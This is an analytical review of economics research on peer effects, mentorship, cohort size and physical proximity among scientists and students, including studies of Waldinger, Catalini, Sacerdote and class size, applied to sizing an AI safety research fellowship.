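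| Azoulay and colleagues, United States | Being near the star made no difference to coauthors | Coauthors on closer topics lost more | Lasting loss of 5–8% |
| Borjas and Doran, Soviet Union | No significant effect | Output rose when rivals left | Output fell when very good coauthors left |
| Bosquet and colleagues, France | No clear effect | Gains from productive colleagues in the same department | Not studied separately from colleagues |

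The evidence on coauthors is the most consistent, since it comes from different sciences, countries and kinds of event. For people working on the same topic, whether the effect is positive or negative seems to depend on whether they are also close enough to help each other. That isn't certain, because Waldinger found no effect among German scientists who shared both a specialty and a department. He studied departures over a few years in the 1930s, whereas Bosquet and colleagues studied arrivals six decades later, and either difference could matter.

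The contrast between coauthors and neighbours is also less stark than it looks. Studies of coauthors measure the value of successful matches, since coauthors have met, liked each other's ideas and finished a paper together. Studies of neighbours average over everyone in the building, including people who never speak. Suppose one colleague in fifty becomes a collaborator who raises a scientist's output by 10%, and the other 49 have no effect. The average colleague then raises output by 0.2%. For someone who writes one paper a year, that is 0.002 papers a year, far too little for Waldinger to detect.

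So a larger cohort could still give fellows more chances to find a collaborator, even if neighbours have no effect on average. But scientists don't have to find collaborators in their own department. Waldinger notes that in Germany in the 1920s and 1930s, many collaborations were between people in different departments, who kept in touch by letter.

### From a star's death to one more fellow

The stars in Azoulay and colleagues' study had an average of 47 coauthors, each of whom lost 5 to 8% of their output when the star died. If the coauthors were about equally productive, each death removed the output of 2.4 to 3.8 full-time researchers, in addition to the star's own. A programme that could expect a similar gain from each extra fellow should expand as fast as its office space allowed.

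But the stars who died were among the top 5% of their profession, and the losses were larger when the star's work was more highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues distinguish what the most talented scientists give to less distinguished ones from what scientists of similar standing give each other. Fellows are of similar standing, so the closest equivalent to the star in a fellowship is a mentor. Talent also isn't the only thing that makes a colleague valuable. Work by Oettl, cited by Bosquet and colleagues, found losses only after the deaths of scientists whom others often thanked in their papers. According to Zhang and Yang, those losses were in the quality of the coauthors' work, not the number of papers.

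A death also ends a relationship that has taken years to build. Two fellows who meet on the first day of a programme have no shared projects, and neither yet knows what the other is good at. Even if they eventually become as valuable to each other as the stars were to their coauthors, little of that value may appear within 12 weeks. Of these studies, only the French one measures what incumbents gain when an individual colleague arrives, and it counts their publications over the next three years.

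Finally, losing one of a few important collaborators is very different from gaining a 120th acquaintance. The stars' coauthors couldn't replace what they had lost, whereas a fellow with 119 peers probably already has someone to ask about most problems. The deaths show that some working relationships matter a great deal, but not how many potential partners a researcher needs in order to find such a relationship. In addition, Azoulay and colleagues studied established faculty members rather than trainees, who may depend much more on the people around them. Waldinger found that losing eminent professors seriously harmed doctoral students in mathematics.

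## Do junior researchers gain more from the people around them?

Waldinger found no significant effect on German professors who lost colleagues in the purge of 1933, but professors, unlike fellows, already know how to do research and whom to ask for help. The purge also took teachers away from doctoral students, so it provides evidence about people at the start of their careers too.

### Doctoral students who lost their professors

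In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He could trace their entire careers, some of which lasted into the 1980s. On average, the students took courses for about four years and then spent three on a dissertation.

The 18% of mathematicians who lost their posts had written 47% of the profession's recent papers, weighted by citations. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost 10 of its 17 professors. Most of them emigrated immediately and could no longer supervise their students, even unofficially.

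Waldinger scored each professor's quality by counting citations to the papers that professor published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, then dividing by eight to get a yearly average. A professor with two such papers, cited 10 and 6 times, would score 2. A department's quality was the average score of its professors. Waldinger then tested whether students' results worsened more in departments where the dismissals lowered this average than in other departments.

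When professors leave, each remaining professor also has more students. Waldinger could separate this effect from the loss of quality, as in his study of professors, because the two did not always occur together. Kiel and Königsberg each had five mathematics professors and lost two, but average quality rose at Kiel, where the dismissed professors had below-average scores, and fell at Königsberg.

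The next table gives his estimates for an increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

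Each effect is more than half the average in its row, which is very large for a single feature of a department. Losing good professors may have done even more harm, because the data cover only students who finished. If some of the weaker students gave up after losing their supervisors, the remaining students would have been stronger on average than before.

Some of the harm could also have come from a change in the student body. Outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin to work with the leading professors, and may have stopped doing so once those professors left. Students there would then have had weaker classmates as well as weaker teachers. This is less of a concern for students who graduated by 1935, most of whom would have started their dissertations before the purge. Waldinger's results didn't change when he left out Jewish students, whom the government was persecuting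 directly.

All of these are effects of senior researchers on junior ones. The study measures how good the professors were, but not how students affected one another.

Times Higher Education reported Waldinger's argument that governments should establish large doctoral programmes at a few excellent universities, because more students would then learn from the best professors. This supports larger cohorts only if those professors can take more students without teaching them worse. Waldinger told the magazine that higher student-teacher ratios did not explain the harm he had found, but his ratio counted everyone studying mathematics, and only about 8% of them went on to a doctorate. A professor can lecture to 100 students almost as easily as to 50, but he can't supervise twice as many dissertations with the same care. The result therefore doesn't tell us how many fellows a mentor can take on.

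### Do beginners depend on their department because they know nobody else?

In a draft of his study of professors, Waldinger suggested that the two groups fared so differently because young researchers don't yet belong to a professional network outside their university, so the local department matters much more to them. A professor who lost a colleague could still write to a coauthor in another city, but a student who lost her supervisor might have known nobody else who understood her dissertation.

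This explanation is plausible, but the difference between students and professors doesn't establish it. Students were also still learning how to choose a problem and write a proof, so they would have needed good teachers even if they had known many mathematicians elsewhere. The outcomes differ too, since the study of professors counted papers per year while the study of students followed whole careers. One test would be to look at the doctoral students, about 30% of the total, who had changed university at least twice and so had probably met professors elsewhere. If networks are the reason, these students should have suffered less when their own department declined.

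Whichever explanation is right, fellows have more reason to want good mentors than more peers. A mentor who has worked in the field for ten years can introduce a fellow to many other researchers, while another newcomer may know hardly anyone. Newcomers can still teach one another a good deal, because one may be an experienced programmer and another may have studied statistics, but we need a different kind of study to measure how much this helps.

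### The share of women in a doctoral cohort

In *Nevertheless She Persisted?*, Bostwick and Weinberg studied how doctoral students affect one another, using records of 2,513 students who entered 31 programmes in science, engineering and related subjects at public universities in Ohio between 2005 and 2009. The average cohort had about 17 students, of whom 38% were women. The share of women varied from year to year within the same programme, and neither applicants nor admissions committees could fully predict it, so Bostwick and Weinberg treated the variation as close to random.

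In cohorts with no other women, a woman was 11.7 percentage points less likely than a man to finish within six years. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of women, or about 21 percentage points, improved women's chances relative to men's by 4.4 points.

That comparison doesn't show that the cohort as a whole did better. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of women in a cohort, a woman's estimated chance of finishing on time rose by 1.2 points and a man's fell by 0.9, and neither change is statistically significant. In an average cohort, the two changes would almost exactly cancel out. The evidence is better for the first year, when most of the effect occurred. With the same increase, a woman was 1.4 points more likely to return for the second year, and the estimated change for men was close to zero.

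Bostwick and Weinberg found that women's first-term grades were slightly better in cohorts with more women, but this could explain at most a quarter of the effect on completion. They found no evidence that women in such cohorts were more likely to get research funding. They suspect that a more welcoming atmosphere helped, but they couldn't measure it directly. The share of women in the cohort one year ahead made no difference, so the effect seems to have come from peers who started at the same time.

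This is good evidence that beginners can affect one another, but it concerns the cohort's composition, not its size. If a programme doubled its intake and kept the share of women at 38%, the main estimate would predict no change. When Bostwick and Weinberg replaced the share of women with the number of women, they found no effect for either sex. When they allowed the effect to vary with cohort size, one more woman improved other women's chances relative to men's by about 2.9 percentage points in small cohorts, and by less in larger ones. Someone who is unusual in her cohort may benefit a great deal from having one person like her, but much less from having a tenth.

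### French students who share a supervisor

Corsini, Pezzoni and Visentin (2022), in *What makes a productive Ph.D. student?*, directly counted the peers of 77,143 students who received doctorates in science, engineering or mathematics in France between 2000 and 2014. They defined a student's peers as the other doctoral students who had the same supervisor at the same time. The average student had 1.76 peers and published 2.37 papers by the year after the thesis defence.

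Each additional peer was associated with a student publishing 0.12 fewer papers, or about 5% of the average. Her papers also received slightly fewer citations, and she had 0.39 fewer coauthors. The lower number of coauthors is surprising if we expect a larger group to offer more people to work with.

The 0.12 figure overstates the loss associated with an average peer. Corsini and colleagues also controlled for the total number of papers that a student's peers wrote, so 0.12 is the estimate for adding a peer who publishes nothing. An average peer wrote about 0.46 papers a year, and each additional paper a year by peers was associated with 0.13 more papers by the student. Adding an average peer is therefore associated with a loss of about 0.06 papers. Even this estimate is uncertain, because a paper that two students write together counts for both.

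Corsini and colleagues report that a student with one peer throughout her doctorate received 0.20 more citations per paper each year than a student with no peers. But they did not account for the peer's stage in her own doctorate in this calculation, and more advanced peers were associated with fewer citations. For a peer at an average stage, the benefit disappears unless the peer's own papers were well cited.

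The more serious problem is that these peers also competed for their supervisor's time. Corsini and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the decline. A student could benefit from every additional peer and still publish less because she sees her supervisor less often. MATS's history has the opposite problem, since its cohorts grew while the number of fellows per mentor fell.

The French study is also observational. Corsini and colleagues controlled for many characteristics of students, supervisors and departments, and the results held when they also controlled for participation in school mathematics contests, a sign of early ability. They still caution that their method doesn't strictly allow causal conclusions. Supervisors who accept many students may differ from those who accept few in ways that publication records don't capture.

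### The physicians who trained at the NIH

Waldinger and the two studies of doctoral cohorts examine parts of a training environment, whereas *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) examines a whole programme. The Associate Training Programs at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave recent medical graduates a relatively short and intense period of research, so they resemble a fellowship more closely than a full doctorate does.

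Azoulay and colleagues studied 3,075 physicians who applied to an NIH program between 1965 and 1975. They compared those who attended with applicants who passed a first screening but were later rejected. Attendees were twice as likely to choose a research career. Over their working lives, they also published more, received more citations and grants, and trained more people who became successful researchers.

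Comparing entrants with serious applicants is much better than comparing them with physicians in general, most of whom may never have wanted to do research. But the NIH didn't choose among the finalists at random. Azoulay and colleagues matched the two groups on information in the records, and selectors may have noticed promise that the records don't show. If so, some of the entrants' later success would have happened anyway.

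Even if selection explains none of the difference, the study can't separate the effect of peers from that of mentors. Entrants gained senior scientists to learn from, time in a leading laboratory and the company of other trainees, while the programme gave rejected applicants none of these. The comparison would look the same whether trainees learned everything from the senior scientists or half of it from one another. Azoulay and colleagues also found that trainees acquired a lasting "translational" style of research, which connects laboratory work with the treatment of patients. They could have learned it from their supervisors, but young physicians training together could also have encouraged it in one another.

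The NIH study does support the claim that a place benefits the person who receives it, and a programme can provide that benefit in cohorts of any size.

### A programme that mapped its fellows' connections

Mentored Training for Dissemination and Implementation Research in Cancer (MT-DIRC) was an American programme for researchers who study how proven methods of cancer prevention and care get into everyday use. It admitted 12 to 14 fellows a year. They attended a five-day summer school in each of two years and had a call of at least an hour with a mentor every month, either alone or with the mentor's other fellows. Each mentor had between one and four fellows, and the programme deliberately put first-year and second-year fellows in the same groups.

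Jacob, Gacad and colleagues (2020), in *The "secret sauce" for a mentored training program*, studied a programme whose fellows and mentors completed a survey every June about whom they were working with. They used the answers to choose 22 of the programme's 55 fellows to interview, picking those with especially many or few connections and especially large or small gains in skill, and 21 agreed.

Many fellows credited accessible and knowledgeable mentors for their success. They also valued the group calls, where they could learn from people at other stages of research. One fellow said that reporting to the group kept their work moving, because "I always had to have a product." Peers could plausibly help in this way, which involves a handful of people who meet regularly.

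The study is very weak evidence of a peer effect. It had no comparison group, and fellows rated their own skills. Its count of connections combined fellows with mentors, so a well-connected fellow might have worked mostly with senior people. Jacob and colleagues counted connections in June 2018, when fellows from the early years had had longer to form them. Connections may also result from success, since people are keen to collaborate with someone whose project is going well. The interviews were mainly about mentoring, and several of the programme's designers helped to write the questions. Because the intake was almost the same every year, the programme's records can't show whether a larger one would have helped.

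### Seniors or fellow beginners?

None of these studies measures what share of beginners' gains comes from seniors, but the French data allow a rough comparison with peers. A one-standard-deviation increase in supervisors' publications was associated with 0.39 more papers per student, and the same increase in peers' publications with 0.23 more. Neither figure is clearly causal, and the one for peers probably partly reflects joint papers and good supervisors who raised everyone's output. The best causal evidence is Waldinger's, which shows that seniors have a large effect. For peers, the best causal evidence is the Ohio study, where the clearest benefit was that women were more likely to stay beyond the first year. Seniors therefore likely account for most of what beginners gain, although nobody has measured both effects in the same experiment.

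No study described here isolates the number of fellow beginners either. The closest evidence is a minor result from Corsini and colleagues, who also recorded the size of each student's doctoral programme. This measure avoids much of the competition for one supervisor's time, because most students in a programme have different supervisors. Each additional 100 students were associated with 0.009 more papers per student over about five years. At that rate, going from 60 people to 120 would produce one extra paper for every 180 people.

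We shouldn't apply this figure directly to a fellowship, because the average French programme had more than 1,000 students, and the first 100 peers could matter much more than the next. Students in larger programmes published slightly more papers in mathematics, physics and engineering, but slightly fewer in medicine, biology and chemistry, which together had 45% of the students. Corsini and colleagues suggest that large programmes may simply be better organised. In a presentation on doctoral completion rates, Pepall (2011) found that programme size made little difference in engineering or the humanities.

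## Does working in the same place help when it lasts only days or weeks?

Most of the colleagues described so far had years to become useful to one another, while fellows have 10 to 12 weeks. The case for bringing fellows together in one office is that working side by side, even briefly, can have lasting effects. Economists have tested versions of this idea by studying laboratories that had to move, a conference cancelled because of a hurricane, and week-long scientific retreats. They found good evidence that contact changes who works with whom, but much less evidence that it makes people produce more.

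### Laboratories that had to move

In 1996, a French report on the dangers of asbestos led the government to ban it from public buildings. The Jussieu university campus in Paris was full of it, so the campus's laboratories moved in five waves between 1997 and 2014 to allow its removal. A separate public agency ran the moves, and labs often had little notice and little say in where they went, so many ended up beside neighbours they hadn't chosen.

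Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used these moves to test whether sharing a building leads two labs to write papers together. The moves brought 383 pairs of labs into the same building and separated 248. Catalini compared each pair before and after the move, and used the other pairs on campus to account for general trends.

In any given year, only 0.4% of lab pairs wrote a paper together. Sharing a building raised that chance by about 1.5 percentage points, roughly three and a half times the original rate, but about 98% of neighbouring pairs would still write nothing together in a typical year. If all 383 pairs had been neighbours, the estimate implies that five or six more would have written a paper together each year.

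Joint work didn't increase for about two years after a move, and then rose gradually. The delay makes the result more believable, because joint papers would probably have started to increase before the move if labs had lobbied for space beside partners they already had in mind. But the delay is discouraging for a 12-week programme, even if much of it was the time that research and publication take.

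New neighbours may also have replaced other partners. While labs were away from their original buildings, the share of their on-campus collaboration with other labs in the same building rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the share with labs elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points. Labs also worked more with their own members. Catalini suspects that the labs' assigned neighbours suited them less well than ones they would have chosen.

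### Better papers, or more varied ones?

Catalini distinguishes the difficulty of finding a collaborator from the difficulty of doing the work together, and being close reduces both. Two labs that can easily work together may try weak ideas they would otherwise have dropped, but may also put more effort into their best ideas because they can talk every day. The first effect lowers average quality and the second raises it, so the average could stay the same while quality varies more.

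This is roughly what happened to the labs that moved. Their average citations barely changed (an estimate of −0.02, with a 95% interval from about −3.3 to 3.2), but the standard deviation of their citations rose by 6.5, and their most cited paper of the year gained about 28 citations. These labs also published more papers, which by itself tends to raise the citation count of the top paper. Catalini treats the figures as descriptive, since a lab's facilities and research plans may have changed at the same time as its neighbours.

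The comparison of pairs is more convincing. Among pairs that wrote together in a given year, moving into the same building added 0.43 papers in the top quarter of their field by citations and reduced the number in the next quarter by 0.39. The estimate for the bottom quarter was also positive, at 0.21, but was not statistically significant. The evidence that neighbours produced more highly cited papers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they produced more little-cited ones, although Catalini couldn't observe projects that were never published. An organiser who mainly wants a few excellent papers could reasonably value a shared office even if it doesn't improve the average paper.

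### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The association had already published the programme, which listed about 4,200 people who were due to spend four days together.

In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin compared these people's later joint papers with those of participants in the three previous meetings. They used a similar conference, held every April, to account for changes across the profession. They left out pairs who were already presenting a paper together.

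Across all the conferences, 15.6% of participants later wrote a paper with another participant within the two years that Campos and colleagues examined. The cancellation reduced this by 2.4 percentage points (interval 0.7 to 4.1). The next table divides the effect by type of coauthor.

| Later wrote with a participant who was | Share of all participants | Effect of the cancellation (percentage points) |
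|---|---|---|
| At a different institution | 12.1% | −2.2 |
| At the same institution | 5.8% | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Presenting on the same theme | 4.9% | −2.5 |
| Presenting on a different theme | 12.8% | −1.2 (not significant) |
| In the same session | 1.8% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| A new coauthor | 14.1% | −1.9 |

The meeting mattered most for people who worked on similar subjects in different places. The effect for people on the same theme was about half of the usual rate, but it fell to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant when Campos and colleagues counted only people who were certain to have attended.

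Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports 624 expected joint papers and 548 actual ones, a loss of 76. The people on the programme could have formed about 8.8 million pairs, so the meeting would have created one partnership for every 116,000 pairs, or one for every 55 people. For a fellowship cohort of 120, which has 7,140 possible pairs, the per-pair rate predicts 0.06 new partnerships and the per-person rate predicts about two.

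The rate per person is the more sensible guide, because almost none of those 8.8 million pairs could have talked in four days. If time constrains fellows in the same way, doubling the cohort doubles the number of partnerships but leaves each fellow no better off.

The lost partnerships didn't detectably reduce output. The estimated effect on total published papers was −0.010 per person, with an interval from −0.051 to 0.030. People who missed the meeting still found about as many new coauthors as they otherwise would have, but elsewhere.

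People whose meeting was cancelled may have found less suitable coauthors. When they published together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower, on a list of 149, than joint papers from meetings that went ahead. Campos and colleagues think that conferences help researchers find suitable partners outside their usual circle. They also tested whether meeting in person helps coauthors improve a paper. If it does, the cancellation should have hurt papers with two authors due to attend more than papers with only one, but they found no difference. The journal rankings cover only pairs who published together, so they don't measure any loss from partnerships that never formed.

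### A week at a Gordon conference

Gordon Research Conferences resemble a fellowship more closely than a huge annual meeting does. Between 80 and 150 scientists who work on the same topic spend a week at a remote site, usually a college campus. They eat together, sleep in dormitories and have informal activities in the afternoons.

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, followed 1,254 people who attended 15 of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995. They matched the attendees with scientists who had similar interests and publication records but hadn't attended, and compared the two groups' papers over the five years before and after the conferences.

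Attendees who had never written with anyone else at the conference went on to average about 0.2 joint papers with other attendees, though this figure could only rise because it started at zero by definition. In a simple comparison with non-attendees, going to the conference appeared to increase their joint work more than tenfold. But people often go to a conference because they are looking for collaborators or already have one in mind. Some experimenters have avoided this problem by choosing at random who meets whom, whereas Chai and Freeman had to estimate how much of the difference came from people's decision to attend. After they adjusted for this, the increase fell to 9.4%.

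The smaller figure, 9.4%, is the increase in one plus the number of joint papers, because Chai and Freeman added one to each count before taking logarithms. For an attendee who would otherwise have written no papers with the others that year, that is about 0.09 extra papers. Attendees who had previously worked with another attendee gained 19.5% on the same scale, or about 0.4 extra papers a year for someone who would otherwise have written one joint paper.

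The adjustment may not remove the bias. Chai and Freeman predicted attendance from a scientist's distance to the venue, years of experience and similarity to the average attendee. This method works only if these traits affect joint work solely by making people more or less likely to attend. But among attendees, those within ten years of their first publication had about 64% more joint papers with other attendees than senior scientists did. Experience therefore seems to affect joint work in other ways too, and the true effect of attending could be larger or smaller than 9.4%.

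The advantage for juniors is still encouraging for fellowships, since most fellows have few contacts in the field. But Chai and Freeman found no clear evidence that the conferences increased collaboration overall. Attendees had averaged 2.7 collaborative papers a year beforehand, and the estimated increase of 2.1% was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Ideas can also spread between people who never write a paper together. de Leon and McQuillin, in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same cancelled meeting to show that presenting a paper raises its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. Tham (2018), in *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, found that scientists who served together on panels reviewing grant applications for the National Institutes of Health cited each other more for up to ten years afterwards.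 The effect was larger for pairs who had met more often. Fellows meet nearly every day for three months, so they may have more to gain than people who meet once.

### How close is close enough?

Even people in the same building may be too far apart to help one another. In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied 251 startups in a large American coworking hub that assigned offices without regard to what companies might learn from their neighbours. They checked whether a startup adopted a web technology that another in the hub already used.

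Having an office within 20 metres of the other startup raised the chance by 3 to 3.5 percentage points, according to *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary from NBER, an American economics research organisation. Beyond 20 metres, a startup on the same floor made no more difference than one on another floor. The exception was startups 21 to 30 metres apart with access to a common area, for which the chance rose by just over 4 points.

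*(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2022), an earlier version of the study, attributed most of the effect to socialising. Startups learned most from dissimilar companies that they socialised with. Having moderately diverse neighbours was associated with better performance, but only among startups that socialised.

Choosing a web tool is much less important than choosing a research question, but fellows ask one another about choices like this every day. If the same 20-metre limit applies to fellows, the seating plan matters more than the size of the cohort. In an office where 30 desks fit within that distance, a fellow has about 30 close neighbours whether the programme has 60 people or 120.

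In *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) asked authors in 15 fields to rate, from 1 to 5, how much particular works they had cited had influenced their own papers, and collected about 12,000 ratings. Authors gave the highest ratings to works from their own institution, especially those on a very different subject. They rated works from their own department lower than works from other departments there.

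Respondents found relatively few works through personal contact. They knew the author for 14% of the works and found 64% through a database search. Knowing the author was associated with a score about 0.35 points higher.

Duede and colleagues see this as evidence that encounters on campus spread ideas, but it could also reflect how people choose what to cite. Economists cite many routine papers in economics, but they have little reason to cite a chemist across the courtyard unless the chemist's work mattered to them. The survey covered only cited works, so it can't show how many nearby colleagues had no influence.

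The evidence seems to conflict on whether people gain more from those who resemble them. At Jussieu, joint work increased more between labs whose earlier papers shared few keywords, although the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference from similar labs. The startup and survey results also suggest that people gain more from those who differ from them, while the political scientists gained most of their new partners within their own theme. These results are compatible if contact mainly helps people who wouldn't have met otherwise. Two labs in the same field on one campus probably know each other already, but two political scientists at distant universities may not. New fellows know few people in AI safety, so even those with identical interests are likely to start as strangers.

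### What happens when people work apart?

Fellows usually scatter after the programme, so it matters whether partnerships last at a distance. At Jussieu, labs that were moved apart were no less likely to write papers together afterwards (the estimated change was an increase of 1.0 percentage point, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.8). But among pairs that did write together, separation led to 0.34 fewer papers in the top quarter by citations.

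The results from Jussieu are weak evidence about fellows who go home to different countries, because researchers in separated labs there could still meet for lunch. The average distance between two labs was 170 metres, and no pair was more than half a kilometre apart.

Communication technology has clearly helped researchers collaborate over longer distances. Campos and colleagues cite studies showing that Bitnet, an early computer network, led to many more collaborations between universities. They also cite evidence that a post at a top university came to matter less for productivity as researchers relied less on local colleagues as coauthors.

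Remote work may be better for keeping contacts than for making them. Duede and colleagues describe a study by Yang and others of tens of thousands of employees at a large technology company during the pandemic. When these employees worked from home, their contacts changed less over time, and fewer of those contacts linked different parts of the company. A remote fellow might therefore do well with a mentor she already knows but have little chance of meeting someone unexpected.

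Output and collaboration can move in opposite directions. Among the American economists studied by Zhang and Yang, the average number of publications rose from 3.06 in 2019 to 3.61 in 2020, while the share of pairs who wrote together fell to its lowest level in a decade. Isolation didn't necessarily cause the rise in publications, since many of the papers dated 2020 must have come from projects that began in shared offices, and the pandemic may have given economists an urgent new subject.

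### Why a three-month programme could miss the benefits

A fellowship that counted papers in its final week would have missed nearly all of these effects. The increase at Jussieu took two years to appear. Campos and colleagues didn't count journal articles until more than two years after the cancelled meeting, because they assumed any articles published earlier were already under way. AI safety researchers often post their work online within months, so their delays should be shorter. Even so, two fellows who meet in June normally have to finish their own projects before starting one together.

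Early results could even point in the wrong direction, because fellows who spend time understanding each other's projects have less time for their own. A sociable cohort might finish the programme with less to show than a solitary one, then overtake it a year or two later.

Waiting longer makes the benefits easier to see but harder to attribute to the programme. Two fellows who publish together in 2029 might have met anyway through a job or a conference, just as the political scientists found other coauthors when their meeting was cancelled. Crediting the programme with every later joint paper would therefore exaggerate its effect.

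An effect as large as the political science meeting's, 2.4 percentage points, would also amount to only about three people in a cohort of 120. If about 16% of fellows normally go on to write with someone from their cohort, the number who do would typically differ by five or six between two cohorts of that size by chance alone.

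## What do classrooms and dormitories show about peers and group size?

Scientists who meet at work or at conferences produce few joint papers, and these take years to appear. Students provide more data sooner, because universities assign thousands of them to rooms and classes at random and grade them every few months. Schools also run classes of very different sizes, so economists have studied group size far more often in education than in science.

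### A better roommate

In *Peer Effects with Random Assignment*, Sacerdote (2001) studied the Dartmouth students whose grades Angrist later reanalysed. Each summer the housing office separated new students' forms by sex and by habits such as staying up late, then shuffled each group by hand. About half the students in the sample had one roommate, and most of the others had two.

The admissions office had given each student an academic index based on test scores and high-school class rank. A roommate in the top quarter on this index raised a first-year student's average grade by about 0.06 points on a four-point scale, or 0.14 standard deviations (SD), compared with a roommate from the middle half. A roommate from the bottom quarter did no detectable harm. Angrist found no benefit from a roommate's test scores when he fitted a straight line, and Sacerdote found none from the academic index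 when he did the same. The top-quarter effect and the lack of a straight-line effect could both be right if only the best roommates help, but dividing students into quarters also creates more chances to find an effect by luck.

The next table shows how students' grades varied with their own and their roommates' positions on the index. The figures are in grade points, relative to a student from the middle half whose roommate was also from the middle half.

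| Student's own position | Roommate in bottom quarter | Roommate in middle half | Roommate in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Middle half | +0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Top quarter | +0.15 | +0.16 | +0.24 |

Weak students earned grades 0.17 points higher with a top roommate than with a weak one. For top students the difference was 0.10 points, though this is less certain, and students in the middle gained nothing. By the final year, students' grades were no longer related to those of their first-year roommates.

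At other colleges, different students gained and lost from their peers. *Peer Effects in Higher Education* used data from three of them. At two, students with middling test scores got somewhat worse grades if their roommate scored in the bottom 15%, whereas top students often seemed unaffected. Because the pattern varies between colleges, the effects are probably small and the details partly noise.

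Roommates may never study together, so a small effect on grades isn't very surprising. Fairlie, Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Peer Effects among College Students*, tested a much closer working relationship by randomly pairing students as partners in an important introductory science course at a large public university. A partner's prior ability had no detectable effect on a student's results. After correcting for the arithmetical problems that Angrist had described, they found limited evidence that partners' results had a small effect on each other. They also found some sign that weak partners held back weak and average students.

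### Tutorial groups and squadrons

Tutorial groups at Maastricht University's business school look more like a fellowship. In each group, about 13 students raise questions at the end of one session, look for answers on their own, and discuss what they found at the next. Feld and Zölitz (2017), in *Understanding Peer Effects*, analysed 39,813 grades from 7,672 students. The school had assigned these students to groups at random, apart from some timetable constraints.

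When classmates' average past grades were one SD higher, a student's grade rose by 1.26% of an SD. On the Dutch ten-point scale, moving from classmates who average 6.5 to classmates who average 7.0 would raise a grade from 6.50 to about 6.52. Past grades measure ability imperfectly, which makes the estimate too low when assignment is random, but a rough correction raises it only to 1.75%. A one-SD increase in the student's own past grades was associated with a grade 56% of an SD higher, about 45 times the increase associated with classmates' past grades.

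The small average effect also includes losses for some students. Students in the top and middle thirds tended to do better with strong classmates and worse with weak ones. Students in the bottom third did worse with either strong or weak classmates than with average ones. Replacing three average members of a group of 15 with high achievers lowered a weak student's grade by about 3% of a standard deviation. That estimate is only marginally significant on its own, but it differs clearly from the results for other students.

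The largest effects come from the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns cadets to squadrons of about 30. In *Does Your Cohort Matter?*, Carrell, Fullerton and West (2009) found much larger effects on grades than earlier studies had, and these effects persisted, though weaker, in later years. They attribute the difference to cadets spending most of their time with their squadron, whereas a roommate is only one of a student's many acquaintances. Sacerdote likewise regarded his roommate estimates as a lower bound on the influence of all of a student's peers.

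We should be careful about using the squadron result to predict the effect of a much abler cohort. If cadets' verbal test scores varied as much as those at Dartmouth, where the SD was 70 points, the averages of random squadrons of 30 would have an SD of only about 13 points. Predicting the effect of a 100-point improvement would therefore mean extrapolating far beyond the data. The redesigned squadrons that Angrist describes also didn't help the weaker cadets. The word "cohort" in the title could also mislead, because the study compares squadrons with better and worse members and doesn't test the effect of increasing a squadron from 30 to 60.

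Reviews of this literature don't settle who gains. IZA World of Labor's *Do social interactions in the classroom improve academic attainment?* lists as a key finding that low achievers benefit most from high-achieving classmates, the opposite of the Maastricht result. It also notes that economists still disagree about the size and shape of peer effects. Education Progress' *Peers affect individual education outcomes*, an overview of work up to 2023, includes a Dutch study in which low- and medium-ability students scored higher in tutorial groups with students of similar ability. *Ability Peer Effects in University* (2015), which reports an experiment that created very different tutorial groups, estimated a sizeable average gain of 0.2 SD for such students from a change in grouping.

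The safest conclusion for a fellowship is that raising average ability does little for the typical person's results and may not help the weakest at all. If a larger cohort brings in slightly weaker applicants, they are therefore likely to do little harm to everyone else's learning.

### What a bigger class changes

None of these experiments varied the number of people in a group. Class-size studies do, but they nearly always change something else as well. If a teacher has an hour for individual help, each of 20 pupils gets three minutes and each of 40 gets a minute and a half. More pupils also means more interruptions. So

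effect of a larger class = (effect of more classmates) − (loss from less teacher time each) − (loss from more disruption).

Comparing large and small classes measures only the left-hand side. A result of zero could mean that extra classmates make no difference, or that they help by exactly as much as the other two changes hurt. A negative result is equally ambiguous, including the one for French doctoral students who shared a supervisor.

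The Tennessee STAR experiment of the 1980s assigned young children at random to smaller or larger classes. Krueger's 1999 analysis found a substantial benefit from the smaller ones, as De Giorgi, Pellizzari and Woolston (2010) recount in *Class Size and Class Heterogeneity*. Other early evidence agreed. Israeli schools follow a rule, which takes its name from the medieval scholar Maimonides, that no class may have more than 40 pupils. A school with 40 children in a year group can put them all in one room, but a school with 41 has to open a second class. For a year group of r children, the rule predicts an average class of

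r / (⌊(r − 1)/40⌋ + 1),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The formula gives 40 pupils for a year group of 40, 20.5 for 41, 40 again for 80, and 27 for 81. Whether a neighbourhood has 40 or 41 ten-year-olds in a given year should be mostly luck, so comparing schools on either side of the line comes close to an experiment.

Angrist and Lavy (1997), in *Using Maimonides' Rule to Estimate the Effect of Class Size*, applied this idea to national tests. In the 1991 tests, fourth and fifth graders in smaller classes scored substantially higher, by about as much as in Tennessee, and disadvantaged children gained most. Third graders, tested in 1992, showed little sign of benefit.

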